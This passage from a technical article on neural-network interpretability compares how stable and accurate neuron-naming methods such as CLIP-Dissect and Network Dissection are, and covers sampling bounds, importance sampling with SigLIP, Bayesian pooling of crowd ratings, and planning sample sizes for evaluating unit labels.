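| CLIP-Dissect | ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.61 |
| Network Dissection | ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| Network Dissection | ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| Network Dissection | ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 |

CLIP-Dissect gave a different name in a third to a half of the runs, even though every run used images from the same set. Some of these changes are probably harmless. If a list contains both "sign" and "signage", small differences between samples can decide which one the method picks.

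Network Dissection was most stable on ViT-B/16, where it gave the same name in 91% of runs. But when *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) used its names to predict the activations of units in that network's last layer, the average correlation with the actual activations was 0.03, compared with 0.18 for CLIP-Dissect. The two studies adapted Network Dissection to the ViT in different ways, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they are a good reason not to treat stability as evidence of accuracy.

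### Whether resampling can guarantee a name

Yan and colleagues also claim a guarantee for the set S of names that their method collects. The method adds names to S, starting with the most frequent, until together they cover, for example, 95 of the 100 runs. If the right name c* is on the candidate list and beats every other name by a margin Δ, a theorem gives a minimum probability that S contains c*.

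The argument is short. Let p_err be the probability that a single run picks a wrong name. If c* is missing from S, at least 95 of the 100 runs must have picked something else. If the runs are independent, then

P(c* in S) ≥ Σ_{i=0}^{94} (100 choose i) · p_err^i · (1 − p_err)^(100 − i)

With p_err = 0.1, this probability is practically 100%. (The paper prints two other versions of this sum, which don't agree with each other. In this example the one in the main text gives 2.4%, and the one at the end of the proof gives practically zero.)

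The K runs aren't independent in the way the theorem requires, because they all resample one probe set and share its gaps. The proof takes p_err from the bound for a probe set freshly drawn from all images, then treats each run as if it used such a set. Suppose one probe set in ten is so unrepresentative that nearly all of its resamples lead to the wrong name, while the other nine nearly always lead to the right one. Then p_err is about 0.1, and the chance that S contains the right name is about 90%, whether K is 100 or a million.

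The guarantee would hold for K separately collected probe sets. It doesn't follow from the proof for resamples, and it can't be right for them in general, because reusing the same images can't always give near certainty.

Even for a single run, the bound on p_err can be too weak to use. Solving r = Δ/2 gives

p_err ≤ 2|C| · exp(−mΔ²/2)

With 1,000 concepts, a margin of 0.05 and 2,500 informative images, the right-hand side of the bound is about 88. A probability is never above 1, so the bound gives no useful limit here. The margin would be much smaller still if the list included near-synonyms.

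Neither the bounds nor resampling cover a change of image source, like the switch from ADE20k to Pascal that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. Resampling ADE20k can show how much a unit's name depends on particular pictures in ADE20k, but not what name the unit would get with Pascal. In the earlier example of a church-organ unit and a probe set without organs, the unit could be named "radiator" in all 100 runs.

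### Fewer labels for the same accuracy

Running another 100,000 images through a network is cheap. Finding out which of them show a concept is not, if people have to look. Oikarinen and colleagues set out to reduce that cost while testing names on a unit's whole range of activations instead of only the strongest images. They use the correlation between the activation a_i of image i and the presence c_i of the concept:

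ρ = average of ā_i · c̄_i

where the bars mean that each list has been shifted and scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk cost $0.004 per judgement of one image. Having three raters judge each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost $600 for one name for one unit. A small random sample is much cheaper but often useless. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of missing it, in which case the correlation is undefined.

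Importance sampling draws the informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. Oikarinen and colleagues draw image i with a probability q_i that is roughly proportional to |ā_i · ĉ_i|, where ĉ_i is a guess at the concept's presence from the image-text model SigLIP. If S is the set of drawn images and N is the size of the collection, the estimate is

ρ_S = (1/|S|) · Σ_{i in S} [(1/N) / q_i] · ā_i · c̄_i

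An image drawn 50 times as often as in uniform sampling thus counts only a fiftieth as much each time.

Suppose SigLIP picks out 100 of 10,000 images as likely examples of a concept, and half of 200 draws come from these 100. To correct for the oversampling, each of those draws gets a weight of 0.02, and each draw from the other 9,900 images gets a weight of 1.98. If 80 of the 100 draws from SigLIP's picks show the concept and none of the others do, the concept's estimated frequency is 80 × 0.02/200, or 0.8%. One more image marked as an example among the other 100 draws would raise the estimate to 1.8%, whether SigLIP had missed a real example or a rater had clicked on the wrong picture.

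In tests on a ResNet-50, importance sampling needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same error. This held in simulations with known labels and in a small trial with five units, 300 images and nine raters per image.

*Beyond Top Activations*, the revised version of the work, shows how much the gain from guided sampling depends on how well SigLIP detects the concept. It groups 2,048 units by SigLIP's AUROC and gives the average relative error in the estimated correlation for 180 images. The last column gives the squared ratio of the errors, which is roughly the factor by which guided sampling reduces the number of labels needed if the error falls as 1/√n.

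| SigLIP's AUROC | Units | Error, uniform | Error, guided | Approximate saving in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 0.271 | 0.268 | None |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 0.408 | 0.351 | 1.4 times |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 0.447 | 0.299 | 2 times |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 0.513 | 0.210 | 6 times |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 0.677 | 0.089 | 58 times |

The method works extremely well for about half of the units, but a model can already find those units' concepts almost perfectly, so human labels add the least there. For concepts SigLIP can't recognize, guided sampling is hardly better than random sampling. Without a guiding model, drawing images in proportion to the square of the standardized activation gives a smaller but still considerable gain.

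### Raters who make mistakes

In the trial, raters disagreed with ImageNet's labels on about 13% of images. This is enough to ruin the result for a rare concept. If 10 of 1,000 images show the concept, a rater with this error rate correctly marks about nine of them but also wrongly marks about 129 of the others.

The usual remedy is to take the majority vote of several raters. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the concept is present. Let π be the probability before anyone has looked, η the error rate, and y the number of raters out of M who say yes. Then

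P(present) = π(1 − η)^y η^(M − y) / [π(1 − η)^y η^(M − y) + (1 − π)η^y (1 − η)^(M − y)]

With π = 0.01 and η = 0.13, two votes out of three give a probability of only 6% that the concept is present, although a majority vote would count it as present. Three votes out of three give only 75%. The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for an ambiguous picture.

This pooling reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the ratings, but only when π came from SigLIP's prediction for each image. With the same π for every image, it did about as well as a majority vote. So the reduction in ratings comes mostly from combining SigLIP's predictions with the human ratings.

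*Beyond Top Activations* gives a rule for when to use SigLIP, human ratings, or both. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 100 human ratings per name combined with SigLIP, or 800 human ratings without it. Combining the two was best between 100 and 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone were best above 1,000.

Estimates of the total saving have come down over time. Oikarinen and colleagues first put it at about 150 times, from $108,000 to $720 for 1,000 names, and then at about 60 times on a workshop poster. *Beyond Top Activations* puts it at about 40 times. The first design used 90 images with two raters each and had an expected error of 12–16% of the true correlation. The revised design uses 180 images with three raters each, costs about $2.20 per name, and has an expected error of 20–25%. Since the expected error is larger even with three times as many ratings, the first estimate was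 probably too optimistic, and the lowest saving is the safest one to plan with.

The best naming method in the revised study was the linear explanation limited to one concept, but *Beyond Top Activations* reports that even its correlation averaged only about 0.2. Its lead depends partly on SigLIP. For the ViT, it scored 0.245 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.157 when π came from SigLIP. Without SigLIP, they scored 0.102 and 0.093, and the difference was not statistically significant. The linear explanations were fitted to SigLIP's outputs, so using SigLIP again in the evaluation may bias the comparison towards them.

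### Choosing n

A researcher can choose n in stages, since neither p nor the right name is known at the start:

1. Choose a source of images that resembles what the network will see, remove near-duplicates, and take one crop per picture.
2. Run 3,000 images and count how many activate each unit. This finds a unit that is active on 0.1% of images with 95% confidence. If 20 of 2,000 images activate a unit, p is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%.
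3. Continue until each unit has at least 20 active images, using 28/p to plan the search. If a unit stays silent, write down the limit 3/n. Then rank the images by pre-activation, synthesize an image, or try another source.
4. Propose a name from these images, including some random ones that activate the unit weakly.
5. Test the name on images that played no part in choosing it. The union bound then no longer has to cover the whole list, and m falls from 2,120 to 738 for one name, or 1,060 for five.
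6. Repeat the naming on resamples of the first set and, if possible, on a second source.

For precision, with an error of 0.05, the plan looks like this:

| Goal | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See one active image | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Collect 20 active images | 280 | 2,800 | 28,000 |
| Test one name on new images | 7,380 | 73,800 | 738,000 |
| Choose among 1,000 names | 21,200 | 212,000 | 2.1 million |

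Recall is measured only on images that contain the concept, so it needs a different sampling plan. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, testing one name takes 738,000 random images, and someone has to find the 738 that show it. Guided sampling can reduce this work if a model recognizes the concept reasonably well. Searching the web for 738 examples is easier, but it will mostly find clear, typical ones, which probably makes recall look too high.

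Running the images through the network is usually quick. At 1,000 images per second, 738,000 images take about 12 minutes. To measure precision, people only have to judge the 738 images that activate the unit, which costs about $9 with three raters per image. But if each rater is wrong 13% of the time, the majority of three will be wrong on about 4.6% of images, almost as much as the 0.05 allowed for sampling error.
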